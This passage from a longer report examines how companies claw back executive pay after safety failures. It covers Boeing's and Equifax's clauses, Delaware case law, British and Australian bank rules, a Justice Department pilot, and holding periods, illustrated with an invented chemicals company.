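Transocean's measures mixed rare disasters with many small injuries, and progress on the small injuries hid the disaster. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell's advice to concentrate on deaths and serious injuries would fix that, but it makes the result depend more on luck. Counting deaths over three years reduces the role of luck. At the company that averages one death every two years, 22 percent of three-year periods pass without a death. If the danger doubles, only 5 percent do, so a clean record becomes better evidence of good management. But the company has to wait longer for a result, and the count for an executive hired in the third year includes deaths from before she arrived.

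A threshold also creates a large penalty for a small difference. Under the rule that Good and Hering describe, a chief executive with a $1 million bonus would keep all of it if a fire damaged 499 buildings and lose all of it if a garden shed brought the count to 500. A sliding scale would remove that jump. If she lost 0.2 percent of the bonus for each building, up to 500, each one would cost her $2,000. The company would then need an accurate count of damaged buildings after every fire its equipment started. Edison's equipment started 178 fires in 2024, most of them presumably small, so the scale would probably need a lower limit, which would create a small jump.

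When money depends on a classification, some people will try to influence it. Nothing in Transocean's filings shows that managers falsified their scores, but they were scoring incidents on rigs they ran. The scores also depended heavily on the method. The company reported a severity rate of 34.0 for 2008, but the rate would have been 43.5 without the allowance it then made for mitigating factors. Its table of deaths for 2010 shows nine, because it leaves out two people killed on the rig who worked for other companies. A policy that counts only harm to employees gives executives a reason to hand dangerous work to contractors.

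The usual safeguards against underreporting are to count everyone the company's operations kill or seriously injure, and to rely on records from coroners, hospitals or fire investigators where they exist. The policy can also make concealment a separate trigger with a larger penalty than the incident itself, so that executives lose more by hiding a death than by reporting it. Outside records take time, and they seldom cover minor injuries or missed inspections. Proving concealment means finding out who knew, which requires the kind of investigation a fixed trigger is meant to avoid. Deaths are much harder to hide than minor injuries, so a trigger that depends only on deaths and other conspicuous harm has less need of these safeguards.

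Fixed triggers also take pay from people who could not have prevented the harm, such as the chemicals company's finance chief. A policy can set different percentages for different roles in advance, much as Edison's committees did afterwards when they cut some bonuses by 40 percent and others by 20. It can also exempt executives who joined after the dangerous decision. If a valve wore out, however, somebody has to decide when that decision was made, and a fixed date such as one year before the explosion will sometimes exempt the wrong person. Lower percentages also give finance chiefs less reason to question a cut in the maintenance budget, and they are often better placed to stop such a cut than anyone at the plant.

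## How a board decides a discretionary recovery

Under a discretionary policy, the board can choose not to recover pay from an executive who could not have prevented the harm, or even from the one who caused it. The outcome depends on how the company worded the policy and on what the directors do in the months after an accident.

### Boeing's safety clause

Boeing has a published clawback clause written specifically for safety, and almost every phrase in it requires the directors' judgment. The company adopted the clause in June 2023 (Boeing, 2023), and its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), a yearly statement to shareholders, still describes it as current. The clause covers any executive who breaks a company policy, law or regulation in a way that makes a product unsafe, and any executive who negligently supervises someone else who does.

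| Words in the clause | What the directors have to judge |
|---|---|
| "shall … have the discretion" | Whether to recover anything. The compensation committee has a power, not a duty |
| "in consultation with the Aerospace Safety Committee" | How far to follow the directors who oversee product safety, who have no veto |
| "any executive" | How far down the company to go, since the policy does not define the term |
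| "negligent conduct in connection with the supervision" | How much checking a careful executive would have done |
| "compromised the safety" | How much extra danger is enough |
| "reasonably could be expected to have" | Whether a near miss was serious enough to count |
| "material adverse impact" | How bad the harm to the company, its customers or the public must be |
| "any Incentive-Based Compensation" | How much to take, and from which years |

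The board may also amend or repeal the policy, or enforce it only in part, so directors could narrow the clause after an accident.

The last phrase in the table covers less than it seems to. Boeing uses the accounting rule's definition, which includes only pay that depends at least partly on a financial measure. For 2025 its chief executive, Robert Ortberg, received a bonus of $3.9 million, RSUs worth $7.9 million and options worth $9.6 million. The bonus clearly fits the definition. The RSUs and options vest with time, although the share price must rise 20 percent before the options are worth exercising. If the definition excludes both, the safety clause covers about 18 percent of his variable pay for the year. In 2026 Boeing replaced the options with performance shares, which the clause does cover, but they make up only 30 percent of executives' long-term awards. Boeing's share plan also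 lets the company take back awards for conduct against its interests, but the examples in the proxy statement are theft, fraud and working for a competitor.

The safety clause has no look-back period either, because the policy's three-year limit applies only to accounting restatements. A committee could therefore try to claim back a bonus from ten years ago, and the executive could reply that nobody meant the clause to go back so far.

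### Equifax's clause

Equifax, a credit-reporting company, suffered a data breach in 2017 that exposed the personal details of more than 140 million people. Equifax's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) summarises its current policy, which lets the compensation committee recover pay after misconduct that causes "significant financial and/or reputational harm". The committee can recover pay from the employee who committed the misconduct and from anyone who "failed to fulfill his or her supervisory responsibility" to prevent it.

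| | Boeing | Equifax |
|---|---|---|
| People | Any executive | Any current or former employee |
| Supervisor's fault | Negligent supervision of someone who broke a rule | Failure to meet a responsibility to prevent someone's misconduct |
| Harm | Actual or likely, to the company, customers or the public | Actual, financial or reputational |
| Pay | Pay that depends on a financial measure | Annual and long-term incentives |
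| Look-back period | None stated | Three years before the company discovers the misconduct |
| Disclosure | Optional | Required, with exceptions |

Equifax counts time-based shares among its long-term incentives, so its policy probably covers most of the pay that Boeing's leaves out. Boeing's clause is better suited to near misses because it can apply before anyone is hurt. Equifax's look-back period can produce odd results. If a manager switched off a security check in 2020 to meet a deadline, did nothing wrong afterwards, and the company found out in 2026, she could lose incentives awarded from 2023 onward but would keep the bonus she earned by taking the shortcut.

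Under both clauses, a supervisor is at fault only if someone below her broke a rule or committed misconduct. Suppose the procedures at the invented chemicals company's plant let a manager postpone work on a valve for budget reasons, and he filled in the right form. Nobody has violated anything, so neither clause covers the chief executive's approval of the budget cut. To cover it, a policy would have to make the decision itself grounds for recovery, for example cutting safety spending without asking what danger it would create.

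Even these clauses are broader than most. According to Debevoise, the pay consultancy FW Cook looked at 45 large companies and found that 64 percent could recover pay for fraud or misconduct, 31 percent for harm to the company and only 6 percent for a failure of risk management.

### Freezing awards and investigating

Neither company's published text sets out a procedure. A careful committee would first stop unpaid awards from vesting or being paid out. At the chemicals company, it would suspend the chief executive's RSUs within days of the explosion, before anyone knew whether she was at fault. Her award agreement would have to permit this. Boeing's policy lets its committee deduct what an executive owes from later pay, as far as tax law allows, but does not mention suspending awards during an inquiry. Employment contracts can also limit a company's power to suspend awards. Under Equifax's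 agreement with its chief executive, his outstanding awards vest in line with their terms if the company dismisses him without cause, or if he chooses to leave on or after 31 December 2027, provided he signs a release of claims. A company that wants the power to freeze awards should make it override such terms.

The committee then needs investigators who do no other work for the company and who report to the directors, not to management. Directors may have their own reasons for wanting a short inquiry. In 2019 the board of McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Stephen Easterbrook, "without cause" over a relationship with an employee, which at the time let him keep millions of dollars in pay. Shareholders sued, alleging that the directors had avoided a thorough investigation because a fight with him would expose their own failure to deal with sexual harassment at the company, and that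 a full inquiry would have found three more relationships. Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the claims against the directors. The judge found that they had worked on the harassment problem throughout 2019, so the facts did not support the alleged motive. Still, directors will have a similar motive whenever they were supposed to be overseeing the problem under investigation.

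Establishing who knew what can be awkward for the same reason. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes what the directors had seen beforehand. Their Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Management repeatedly reported defects from suppliers, repairs to faulty work and problems with tracking tools. In October 2023 the board approved a $100 million investment in Spirit AeroSystems, the struggling supplier that made about 70 percent of each 737 MAX.

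Suppose the compensation committee had asked whether an executive supervised Spirit carelessly. If she had answered that she reported the defects and the board approved the remedy, the directors would have been judging their own decision along with hers. The Aerospace Safety Committee, which advises on recovery, would have been no more impartial. Its members know the most about the product because they monitored it, so they would have been judging their own work too. A board can reduce this problem by giving the decision to directors who joined after the events, though it may have only one or two.

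### Judging fault

Next the committee has to separate misconduct from negligence and bad luck. At the chemicals company, each of these would fit a different set of facts:

- The chief executive told the plant to leave the valve in place, knowing that the procedures required its replacement. That is misconduct.
- She cut the budget and never asked which work the plant would drop, although an engineer had sent her office a warning. That is probably negligence.
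- The valve was well within its replacement date and had a flaw that no inspection could have found. That is bad luck, even if she had cut the budget.

Knowing that two people died makes the second set of facts look worse than it did in Year 1, and makes the third set look like the second. The committee should therefore ask investigators to reconstruct what she could have known when she approved the budget.

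A written finding of negligence would greatly help the families of the dead workers, who are suing the company for negligence, so the company's lawyers will probably advise the committee to wait until the lawsuits end. Zurn dismissed the shareholders' suit over the door plug in August 2026, 31 months after the accident. By then the time-based shares that Boeing granted its executives in 2023 had vested, though the performance shares granted with them paid nothing. Unless the committee has frozen the awards, waiting can let the executive keep them.

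The committee can also recover pay without blaming anyone. Edison International did something similar when it cut bonuses after the Eaton fire and said the cuts were no reflection on anyone's performance. A no-fault recovery gives the families' lawyers less to quote, but it gives up the main advantage of discretion, the board's ability to distinguish between people.

### Setting the amount

Neither Boeing nor Equifax publishes a formula for the amount to recover after a safety failure. A board could reasonably start with the variable pay for the years the danger continued and recover a share based on fault: all of it for misconduct, perhaps a third to two thirds for negligence, and nothing for bad luck. If the company publishes these bands in advance, the committee has less room to be generous to a colleague.

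McDonald's had no set bands for pay reductions when it punished its head of human resources, David Fairhurst. According to the shareholders' complaint, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage, Fairhurst pulled an employee onto his lap at a party in November 2018. The company supposedly had a zero-tolerance policy. The chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, a close friend of Fairhurst, proposed that he lose half of his target bonus for the year and sign a release, and the audit committee agreed. The complaint contains no explanation for choosing half. A year later the company dismissed Fairhurst for cause after another incident.

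Reducing a bonus for the current year is simpler than recovering one already paid. Boeing's committee multiplies each executive's annual bonus by a personal score between 0 and 120 percent, so it can cancel a bonus before the executive receives it.

An executive's next employer can undo even a well-judged recovery by reimbursing the executive. When Jesus Malave left Lockheed Martin to become Boeing's finance chief in 2025, Boeing gave him $8.5 million in cash to make up for awards he had forfeited and vested shares that Lockheed had clawed back. Boeing's proxy statement mentions no misconduct, and Lockheed presumably recovered the shares because he was leaving. But an executive who loses $600,000 after an explosion could ask her next employer for similar compensation. The accounting rule's ban on compensating executives for a clawback applies to the company that recovers the pay, so it would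 not stop a new employer from doing so.

### The hearing and the exit

The committee should show the executive the investigators' findings before it decides, and give her time to respond with the help of her own lawyer. She may correct a mistake in the findings, and she will find it harder to persuade a court later that the committee acted arbitrarily.

At the hearing, her lawyer is also likely to offer a deal in which she resigns at once and helps with the lawsuits if the company gives up its claims against her. This is attractive to a board that needs a new chief executive and does not want to fight the old one in public. But if the release covers every claim, the company cannot recover anything later, even if investigators find that she hid the engineer's warning. The board can exclude claims under the clawback policy from the release, or at least claims based on anything she concealed.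 She will want something in return, because a release is worth money. Boeing paid Lockheed $2 million in connection with a release of claims relating to Malave's employment at Boeing.

Standard exit terms often protect only the company. Since 2025, for example, Boeing's executives have had to release their own claims before awards vest on a layoff. That release does not stop the company from pursuing the executives, so the risk to a later recovery comes from separately negotiated agreements in which both sides give up their claims.

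### Recording and disclosing the decision

The committee should write down the facts it relied on, which directors stepped aside, and why it chose the amount, even if it is zero. Board records helped the directors in the McDonald's and door plug cases, where the judges relied on minutes, memos and presentations to conclude that the directors had paid attention. Some lawyers will still prefer minutes with little detail because shareholders may obtain them.

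Boeing's board may disclose a safety recovery "where appropriate" but does not have to. Equifax's policy is stricter: if the misconduct is already public, the company must disclose a decision to act, the number and seniority of the people affected, and the total amount. However, the committee can withhold all of this if disclosure would likely cause or worsen litigation, and a serious safety failure almost always leads to litigation. Equifax's summary of the policy also does not require the committee to disclose a decision to recover nothing.

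### How far Delaware law protects a refusal

Delaware law governs the directors of Boeing, McDonald's and many other large American companies. Under its business judgment rule, a court will not replace a board's decision with its own if the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the outcome. The closest parallels to a board's refusal to recover pay are cases in which boards let executives leave on better terms than they might have deserved.

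Shareholders have usually lost these cases. In the McDonald's case, Laster wrote that the rule protects directors who decide in good faith, even if their decision is objectively wrong. Even if the directors had been careless, a clause in the company's charter would have shielded them from liability. Laster also rejected the shareholders' claim that the exit terms were waste, meaning a deal so one-sided that no rational person would approve it.

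According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, a shareholder of the clothing company lululemon argued that the board had signed a separation agreement with its chief executive to protect itself from claims of poor oversight. Kinne and Sager report in *Derivative Suit Dismissed for Failing to Plead Demand Futility* that the court dismissed the suit. Hewlett-Packard's directors agreed to severance for Mark Hurd after their own investigation found that he had broken the company's standards of conduct, and a suit over that decision was also dismissed, according to Potter Anderson's *Zucker v. Andreessen*. One exception was Disney, where the Court of Chancery let shareholders sue over the hiring and departure of Michael Ovitz because they alleged that directors had knowingly or intentionally failed to take care, though the directors later won at trial.

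None of these rulings concerned a safety clawback, but their reasoning should apply to one. A board that investigates, hears the executive and records a plausible reason for recovering nothing would very likely win. The rule protects decisions, so directors who never considered recovery could not rely on it. Shareholders would still have trouble holding them liable, because a claim of failed oversight requires bad faith.

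Most of these suits fail even earlier, over who has the right to bring them. The claim to an executive's pay belongs to the company, so a shareholder who wants to pursue it must first ask the board to do so or show that most of the directors could not consider the request impartially. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the court found that a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability on all but one of the claims, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The suit against them went ahead and ended in a $237.5 million payment to the company. In the door plug case, Zurn found that Boeing's directors had been attentive to safety and that no report had put them on notice of continuing violations. She dismissed the suit because they could consider a request impartially.

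A director who approved a budget that she must now call negligent has an obvious reason to be lenient with the executive, but the law will generally ignore that conflict unless her own conduct came close to bad faith. Shareholders could have pointed to a majority of compromised directors if Boeing's board had refused to recover executives' pay after the crashes, but not if it had refused after the door plug failure.

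### What shareholders can do

Shareholders can start by using their right under Delaware law to inspect company records, as the pension funds in the door plug case did before filing their complaint. Morris James, a Delaware law firm, warns that a shareholder who formally asks the board to act and is refused faces an even harder case than one who sues without asking. Its example is a suit over Mattel's severance plan by a shareholder who had not obtained the relevant records.

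Shareholders can also vote against directors or against executive pay, but the pay vote is advisory and covers the whole package. At Boeing's meeting in April 2026, about 90 percent of the votes for or against executive pay were in favour, according to results reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. That figure doesn't measure shareholders' views on clawbacks separately.

A strong lawsuit can change a company's rules even without a judgment. Boeing created its Aerospace Safety Committee as part of the settlement over the 737 MAX crashes, and that committee now has a say in safety clawbacks.

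### The case for discretion

The door plug failure killed nobody, so a fixed trigger that depended on deaths would not have allowed any recovery. Boeing's clause covers any breach that could reasonably be expected to do serious harm, so its committee could at least consider the case. No drafter can list every way a complicated product might fail, but a broad clause applies even to failures that nobody imagined when the company adopted it.

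A board with discretion can also match the penalty to the person, for example by sparing the chemicals company's finance chief. The accounting rule does not allow this, and Peirce cited an estimate that it could apply to as many as 50,000 people. Under a policy like Equifax's, the committee could seek to recover pay from a plant manager who had since left. It could also be lenient with an executive who reported her own mistake on the first day, whereas a simple fixed trigger would take as much from her as from an executive who hid the same mistake.

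These advantages depend on directors being willing to find fault. That is easier when the failure began far from the boardroom, for example when managers at one plant forged inspection records. If the failure followed a company-wide maintenance cut that the directors had approved, they could recover pay only by criticising their own decision.

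## Rules that make a board consider recovery

A mandatory review requires directors to consider recovery even when they would rather not examine their own decisions. Bank regulators in Britain and Australia have developed this kind of rule furthest. Some of their rules require a firm only to consider cutting pay, while others require a cut but let the firm choose the amount.

### British banks

Two regulators supervise pay at British banks. The PRA is responsible for the banks' financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for how they treat customers and markets. According to the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), the FCA has replaced most of its own pay rules for these banks with references to the PRA's rules, which the FCA will enforce as if they were its own.

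The rules apply to "material risk takers", meaning directors, senior managers and other staff whose work can significantly affect the bank's risks. The *Remuneration* part of the PRA's rulebook sets out three duties.

| Pay | What triggers the duty | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Any variable pay | The bank's own criteria, which must cover people responsible through their role or seniority | "Consider" a reduction |
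| Deferred pay that has not vested | Evidence of misbehaviour or material error, a material fall in financial performance, or a material failure of risk management | It "should reduce" the pay |
| Pay that has vested | Evidence of misbehaviour or material error, or a material failure of risk management | "Make all reasonable efforts" to recover "an appropriate amount" |

The duties to reduce and recover pay are weaker than they look. If a bank ignores "should reduce", the PRA can use the lapse only as evidence that the bank broke a broader, enforceable rule, under which pay may vest only if performance justifies it. The clawback duty is worded as a "must", but the bank decides whether recovery is reasonable by weighing all the relevant factors. After a failure of risk management, those factors include how close the person was to the failure and how senior they were.

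Poor results can justify cancelling unvested pay, but not recovering pay that has vested. Doyle Clayton's *Bonus Clawbacks* (2014) reports that the PRA first proposed wider grounds for clawback, then narrowed them in 2014. According to National Law Review, the British rules differed most strikingly from the American accounting proposal in their grounds for recovery, as the American proposal required no evidence of fault.

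If the invented chemicals company were a bank, a material failure of risk management would be enough to make its committee consider recovery, even if nobody had broken a rule. Under Boeing's or Equifax's clause, the committee could close the case for lack of a broken rule. The PRA's *Remuneration* (2025), which sets out what the regulator expects from banks, states that such a failure is enough even if the bank loses no money. The committee would start by presuming that the chief executive should lose some of her RSUs, and would then decide how much of her cash bonus to pursue.

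The PRA also describes how the review should work. After a serious failure, the pay and risk committees should receive relevant information, such as an analysis of the causes and a review of who was accountable, directly or through seniority. The bank should freeze the awards of anyone under investigation until it has reached a decision and told them. It should give its reasons in writing and keep records of the value of every reduction, by incident and employee. If it acts before it knows the full cost of the failure, it should revisit the amount later.

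The PRA lists nine factors for setting the amount, including fines, harm to customers, damage to reputation and disruption to services, but gives them no weights. One bank could cut bonuses by 10 percent and another by 60 percent after the same failure, and both could say they had followed the list.

### Seven years, or ten

The clawback period for most well-paid risk takers is at least seven years from the date of the award. For people in the most senior roles, the bank can extend it to at least ten years if the bank or a regulator has begun an investigation that could lead to recovery. The bank must notify the executive before the seven years are up. If a bank awards its chief executive a bonus in March 2027 and starts an investigation in 2033, it has until March 2034 to extend the period to March 2037 or later. If nobody suspects anything until 2035, the bank can no longer extend the period.

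At the chemicals company, the committee paid the Year 1 bonus early in Year 2, so a seven-year period would end early in Year 9. If the valve had held for eight years, the explosion would probably have come just after the period ended. The extension would not have helped, because nobody would have been investigating a valve that still worked.

The minimum clawback period is shorter for risk takers who earn no more than £660,000 in total, with no more than a third of it as variable pay. For them, it is five years for the deferred part of a bonus and one year for the rest. The smallest banks do not have to apply malus or clawback.

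The PRA also restricts two ways of avoiding a loss that the American accounting rule leaves open. Staff at British banks must promise not to use insurance to undermine their pay terms. The other way is for a new employer to replace awards a recruit forfeited by leaving, as Boeing did for its finance chief. If both employers are banks under these rules, the new one's contract must let it cut the replacement award when the old bank reports a reason to do so.

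### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the regulators let banks pay deferred bonuses sooner. The best-paid senior managers previously had to wait at least seven years for the last of their deferred pay, and three years for the first, under the PRA's *Remuneration Structures*. The minimum is now four years for everyone subject to the deferral rule, and a quarter of the deferred amount can vest each year. Banks may apply the shorter period to awards they made under the old rules.

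The PRA justified this with its analysis of recent cases. Banks discovered about 70 percent of bad outcomes within four years of the decisions that caused them, but fewer than half within three. Malus is less useful than the 70 percent figure suggests, because when a failure comes to light late in the fourth year, three quarters of the deferred award may already have vested.

The seven-year clawback period remains, though A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform significant flexibility unlocked* notes that it becomes shorter for some risk takers. For example, the rules no longer set a six-year minimum for some managers' deferred pay.

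The same reform added the duty to consider cutting the pay of people further up the management chain. Banks supported the idea but asked what would count as a reasonable adjustment and how serious an event had to be. The PRA declined to set a threshold because doing so would "fetter firms' discretion". It also let banks decide which incidents need a review of who was accountable. A bank can therefore avoid much of the review by deciding that an incident was minor, and its directors are tempted to do so even when the incident was serious.

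The new duty applies to performance years that begin after 16 October 2025. At a bank that uses calendar years, the committee will first apply the duty to annual bonuses when it settles those for 2026 in early 2027.

### Australia's duty to reduce pay

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. Its pay standard, CPS 511, goes further than the British duty to consider. According to APRA's *Prudential practice guide CPG 511 Remuneration* (2026), a firm must take reasonable steps to reduce variable pay after any of these:

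- misconduct that leads to significant adverse outcomes
- a significant failure to manage financial or non-financial risk
- a significant failure or breach of duties on accountability, fitness or compliance
- a significant error or misstatement in the criteria that the firm used to set the pay
- significant adverse outcomes for customers, beneficiaries or counterparties.

The reduction must be proportionate to the severity of the outcome. The law therefore determines that pay should fall, but the firm judges by how much. The firm also judges whether the event was "significant", a word that appears in all five grounds.

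The fourth ground would cover a safety bonus based on a false injury rate, which the American accounting rule does not. The fifth ground does not require fault, but it protects customers and others with financial claims on the firm, not its workers. For two deaths at a plant to qualify, they would have to count as a failure to manage non-financial risk.

The guidance that accompanies the standard is not enforceable, but it addresses several weaknesses of discretion. APRA recommends a severity scale that uses example cases and precedents to indicate how much pay people should lose. It advises firms to record every decision, including decisions not to reduce pay. A board can make an initial reduction promptly and revise it once the full harm is clear, which is better than waiting years for litigation to end. If junior staff lose pay, the firm should consider whether executives should too. The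 firm should not make up for lost pay with a higher salary.

APRA also warns boards not to wait until a problem becomes public before acting, and not to excuse bad outcomes because people meant well. These rules don't cover airlines such as Qantas, whose board cut executive pay after a public outcry.

A separate Australian law, the Financial Accountability Regime, is stricter about individuals. It replaced an earlier regime for bank executives in March 2024 and was extended to insurers and pension trustees a year later. It gives each senior executive personal duties, such as acting with due skill, care and diligence. The firm's pay policy must provide that an executive who breaches a duty loses variable pay in proportion to the breach, and the firm must make the reduction even if its board thinks the executive is too valuable to punish.

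That law works through deferred pay and does not require clawback. Its predecessor didn't require it either, as Conventus Law (2019) pointed out when APRA was proposing to add a clawback period of two to four years after vesting. An executive who has already received all their pay is therefore exposed to recovery mainly under CPS 511.

| Rule | Did a qualifying event occur? | Must pay fall? | By how much? |
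|---|---|---|---|
| US accounting rule | The restatement settles it | Yes, with narrow exceptions | Formula |
| Financial Accountability Regime | Firm judges whether the executive breached a duty | Yes | Firm judges, in proportion to the breach |
| CPS 511 | Firm judges whether the event was significant | Firm must take reasonable steps | Firm judges, in proportion to severity |
| PRA clawback duty | Bank judges whether the failure was material | Only if the bank finds recovery reasonable | Bank judges |
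| PRA duty to consider | Bank applies its own criteria | No | Bank judges |

### The duty to report under the UK Code

Most British listed companies are not banks, and for them the main pressure comes from disclosure. The 2024 UK Corporate Governance Code applies to financial years that began in or after January 2025. A company should describe when it could recover pay, explain why it chose the period for recovery, and report whether it used its powers in the past year and, if so, why. The Code works by "comply or explain", so a company may depart from it if it explains why.

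Under the Code, a company is expected to give a reason only if it has used malus or clawback. The chemicals company could report in the year of the explosion that it had used neither, and readers would not know whether the committee had considered the question at length or not at all. A better rule would require the company to name any serious event of the year and confirm that the committee considered recovery after it. APRA advises firms to record decisions against a reduction, which is the right information to document, but firms can keep the record private.

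Any company, including an AI developer, can require a review in its own policy. But no regulator would inspect its records, so it would have to publish enough for shareholders to check that the review took place.

### The American bank rule that never arrived

Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act required six US agencies to write joint rules against incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The agencies proposed versions in 2011 and 2016 but finished neither. In May 2024 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, and two other agencies approved the 2016 text again, and the credit union regulator followed.

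The 2016 proposal would have required larger institutions to consider cutting the unpaid awards of senior executives and other major risk takers after certain events, such as a material failure of risk management, or inappropriate risk-taking even if it lost no money. Their pay agreements would also have had to allow clawback for seven years after vesting, for fraud, for misconduct that did significant harm, and for deliberately misrepresenting the information behind an award. The institutions would not have been required to use that clawback power.

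Under such a rule, Silicon Valley Bank's pay committee would probably have had to formally consider cutting pay. It could still have decided against cuts, but it would have had to justify that decision to the bank's supervisors.

The Act requires the agencies to write the rules jointly, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join the 2024 proposal. In March 2025 the FDIC withdrew its staff's authority to publish the text. The project now appears dormant, and American banks have no equivalent of the British and Australian duties.

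### The Justice Department's discount

In March 2023 the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, which prosecutes corporate fraud and bribery among other crimes, began a three-year pilot to encourage companies to recover pay. Every company that settled a case with the division had to build compliance into its bonus system. A company that cooperated fully and tried in good faith to recover pay from wrongdoers could also deduct the amount recovered from its fine. The deduction covered pay recovered from supervisors too, but only if they knew of the misconduct or deliberately ignored it. Pay recovered from a chief executive who had merely failed to ask about a safety problem would not have qualified.

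The company kept whatever it recovered, and its fine fell by the same amount. Recovering $600,000 therefore left it $1.2 million better off before legal fees, which could justify a claim that would otherwise cost more in fees than it brought in. A company that tried and failed to recover the money could still reduce its fine by up to a quarter of the amount it sought.

| Company | Settlement | Bonuses withheld | Criminal penalty | Discount as a share of the penalty before it |
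|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albemarle, a chemicals maker | September 2023 | $763,453 | $98.2 million | 0.8 percent |
| SAP, a software company | January 2024 | $109,141 | $118.8 million | 0.1 percent |

Both companies had paid bribes abroad to win business. They earned the discount by withholding bonuses they had not yet paid, so neither case involved a clawback in the strict sense. SAP still had to fight substantial litigation to defend withholding $109,141, so its legal costs may well have exceeded the discount. The figures also don't show that the pilot caused the companies to withhold the bonuses. Albemarle was investigating the bribery before the pilot existed and might have withheld them anyway.

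The pilot's term ended in March 2026, when the department had said it would decide whether to extend or change the scheme, so a company should check the current policy before counting on a discount. In any case, other prosecutors would probably handle a case over a fatal explosion, unless the company had also committed fraud.

### Whether boards cut pay when they have to consider it

British banks have had to make bonuses recoverable since January 2015, which should be long enough to tell whether the duty works. But neither the PRA nor APRA appears to publish regular figures on how often firms cut pay after a failure, or by how much. The PRA expects banks to hold these figures for every incident and employee and provide them on request, so it could publish a total with little extra work.

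In a British review, only one of 100 companies reported using malus or clawback. That finding is a poor substitute for direct evidence on rules that make a board consider recovery, because the review tested disclosure under the Code and most of the companies had no legal duty to consider recovery.

The limited evidence suggests that a review is more likely to reduce pay executives have not yet received than to recover pay they already have. The two Justice Department cases and the FSB's survey of regulators fit this pattern. None of this evidence shows that requiring boards to consider cuts makes them cut pay more often. Counting reductions would not settle the question either, because a bank with few reductions may have had few failures. APRA treats heavy reliance on reductions as a reason to look for deeper problems in how a firm manages risk or designs its pay.

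A fairer test would compare how much pay executives lost after similar failures with and without the duty. The 2025 reform makes this possible because it gave British banks their first explicit rule on considering managers further up the chain. If the PRA collected records of failures from before and after the reform, it could see whether senior managers now lose pay more often. The first useful figures would come from the bonuses that banks settle in 2027.

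## Keeping pay within reach until the harm is known

Even a company with a clear trigger and a willing board may recover very little. By the time it acts, the executive may have sold her shares, paid tax on them and spent the rest. The seven-year rule for British banks gives them a right to reclaim a bonus, but it doesn't keep the money available. A company is much more likely to recover the pay if it still holds it when the harm is discovered.

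### Cancelling, holding in escrow and suing

The cheapest method is to cancel shares that have not vested. The committee passes a resolution, and the company never delivers the shares. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that a company can cut unpaid pay on its own authority and leave the employee to challenge the decision. It may have to sue the employee to claw back money it has already paid. Cancelling pay can still lead to litigation, as it did when SAP withheld $109,141 in bonuses.

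A company can also put vested shares in escrow, where an outside agent holds them for a set period. The executive owns the shares and usually receives the dividends, but she cannot sell them. If the escrow agreement allows it, the agent returns the shares to the company when the committee decides to recover them. A simple holding period is weaker because the executive only promises not to sell. The shares stay in her own account, so the company has to get them back from her. Under either arrangement, the company should forbid her to hedge the shares or borrow against them, since she could then protect their value or turn it into cash without selling.

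Suing for money the executive has already received is the last resort. Suppose the company claims $600,000, has a 60 percent chance of winning and expects to spend $250,000 on lawyers. On average it would gain $110,000. If the executive has spent half the money and has no other assets worth seizing, the company would lose $70,000 on average. One firm at the FSB's workshop had won clawback and malus cases in court. But participants also reported that courts in southern Europe are more willing to enforce a clawback when there is some link to guilt, which makes a no-fault trigger harder to enforce there.

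| Method | Who has to go to court | Main cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel unvested shares | The executive | The committee's time | High |
| Take vested shares from escrow | Usually the executive | The agent's fees, and perhaps a dispute over who owns the shares | Fairly high if the agreement is clear |
| Sue for money already paid | The company | Years of legal fees | Low, and she may be unable to pay |

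Nobody appears to have published success rates for the three methods, so the last column is a judgment based on who holds the pay and who has to sue.

### A four-year award, with and without a holding period

Suppose the invented chemicals company grants its chief executive $4 million in RSUs at the start of Year 1, and a quarter vest at the end of each year. The share price stays the same. As the shares vest, she gives up 40 percent of them to pay tax and sells the rest as soon as she can. If there is a holding period, an escrow agent keeps her after-tax shares for two years after they vest.

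If the harm emerges halfway through Year 2, the company can cancel the $3 million that has not vested. A holding period raises the total it can take to $3.6 million, because the agent still has $600,000 of the shares from the first quarter to vest, which she would otherwise have sold already.

By the middle of Year 6, the whole award has vested. Without a holding period, the company would have nothing left to take and would have to sue. With one, only the shares that vested at the end of Year 4, worth $600,000, are still in escrow, because the agent has already released the first three quarters of the award.

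| Design of the $4 million award | Within reach in mid-Year 2 | Within reach in mid-Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter vests each year, no holding period | $3.0 million | Nothing |
| A quarter vests each year, two-year holding period | $3.6 million | $0.6 million |
| All of it vests at the end of Year 4, no holding period | $4.0 million | Nothing |
| All of it vests at the end of Year 4, two-year holding period | $4.0 million | $2.4 million |

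The vesting schedule therefore matters as much as the holding period. If the whole award vests at the end of Year 4, the same two-year hold keeps four times as much within reach in Year 6. But she would wait four years for her first share, so she would probably ask for a larger award. Under all of these designs, the company holds none of the award by Year 7.

These figures also leave out any fall in the share price after the accident. If the price fell by a third, the $3.6 million would become $2.4 million. The executive would bear that loss even if the board recovered nothing, because she could not have sold the shares beforehand.

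### Consent and California's wage law

A company generally needs the executive's agreement before it can take back something she owns, so it should put the recovery terms in each award agreement and have her sign before she receives the award. A board that adopts its first clawback policy after an explosion will struggle to apply it to shares that vested years earlier.

In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, even a signed agreement may not allow a company to take back pay it has already handed over. The state's labour code, in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 221* (2024), makes it unlawful for an employer to "collect or receive from an employee any part of wages theretofore paid". Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide, notes that employers cannot avoid the wage rules by private agreement.

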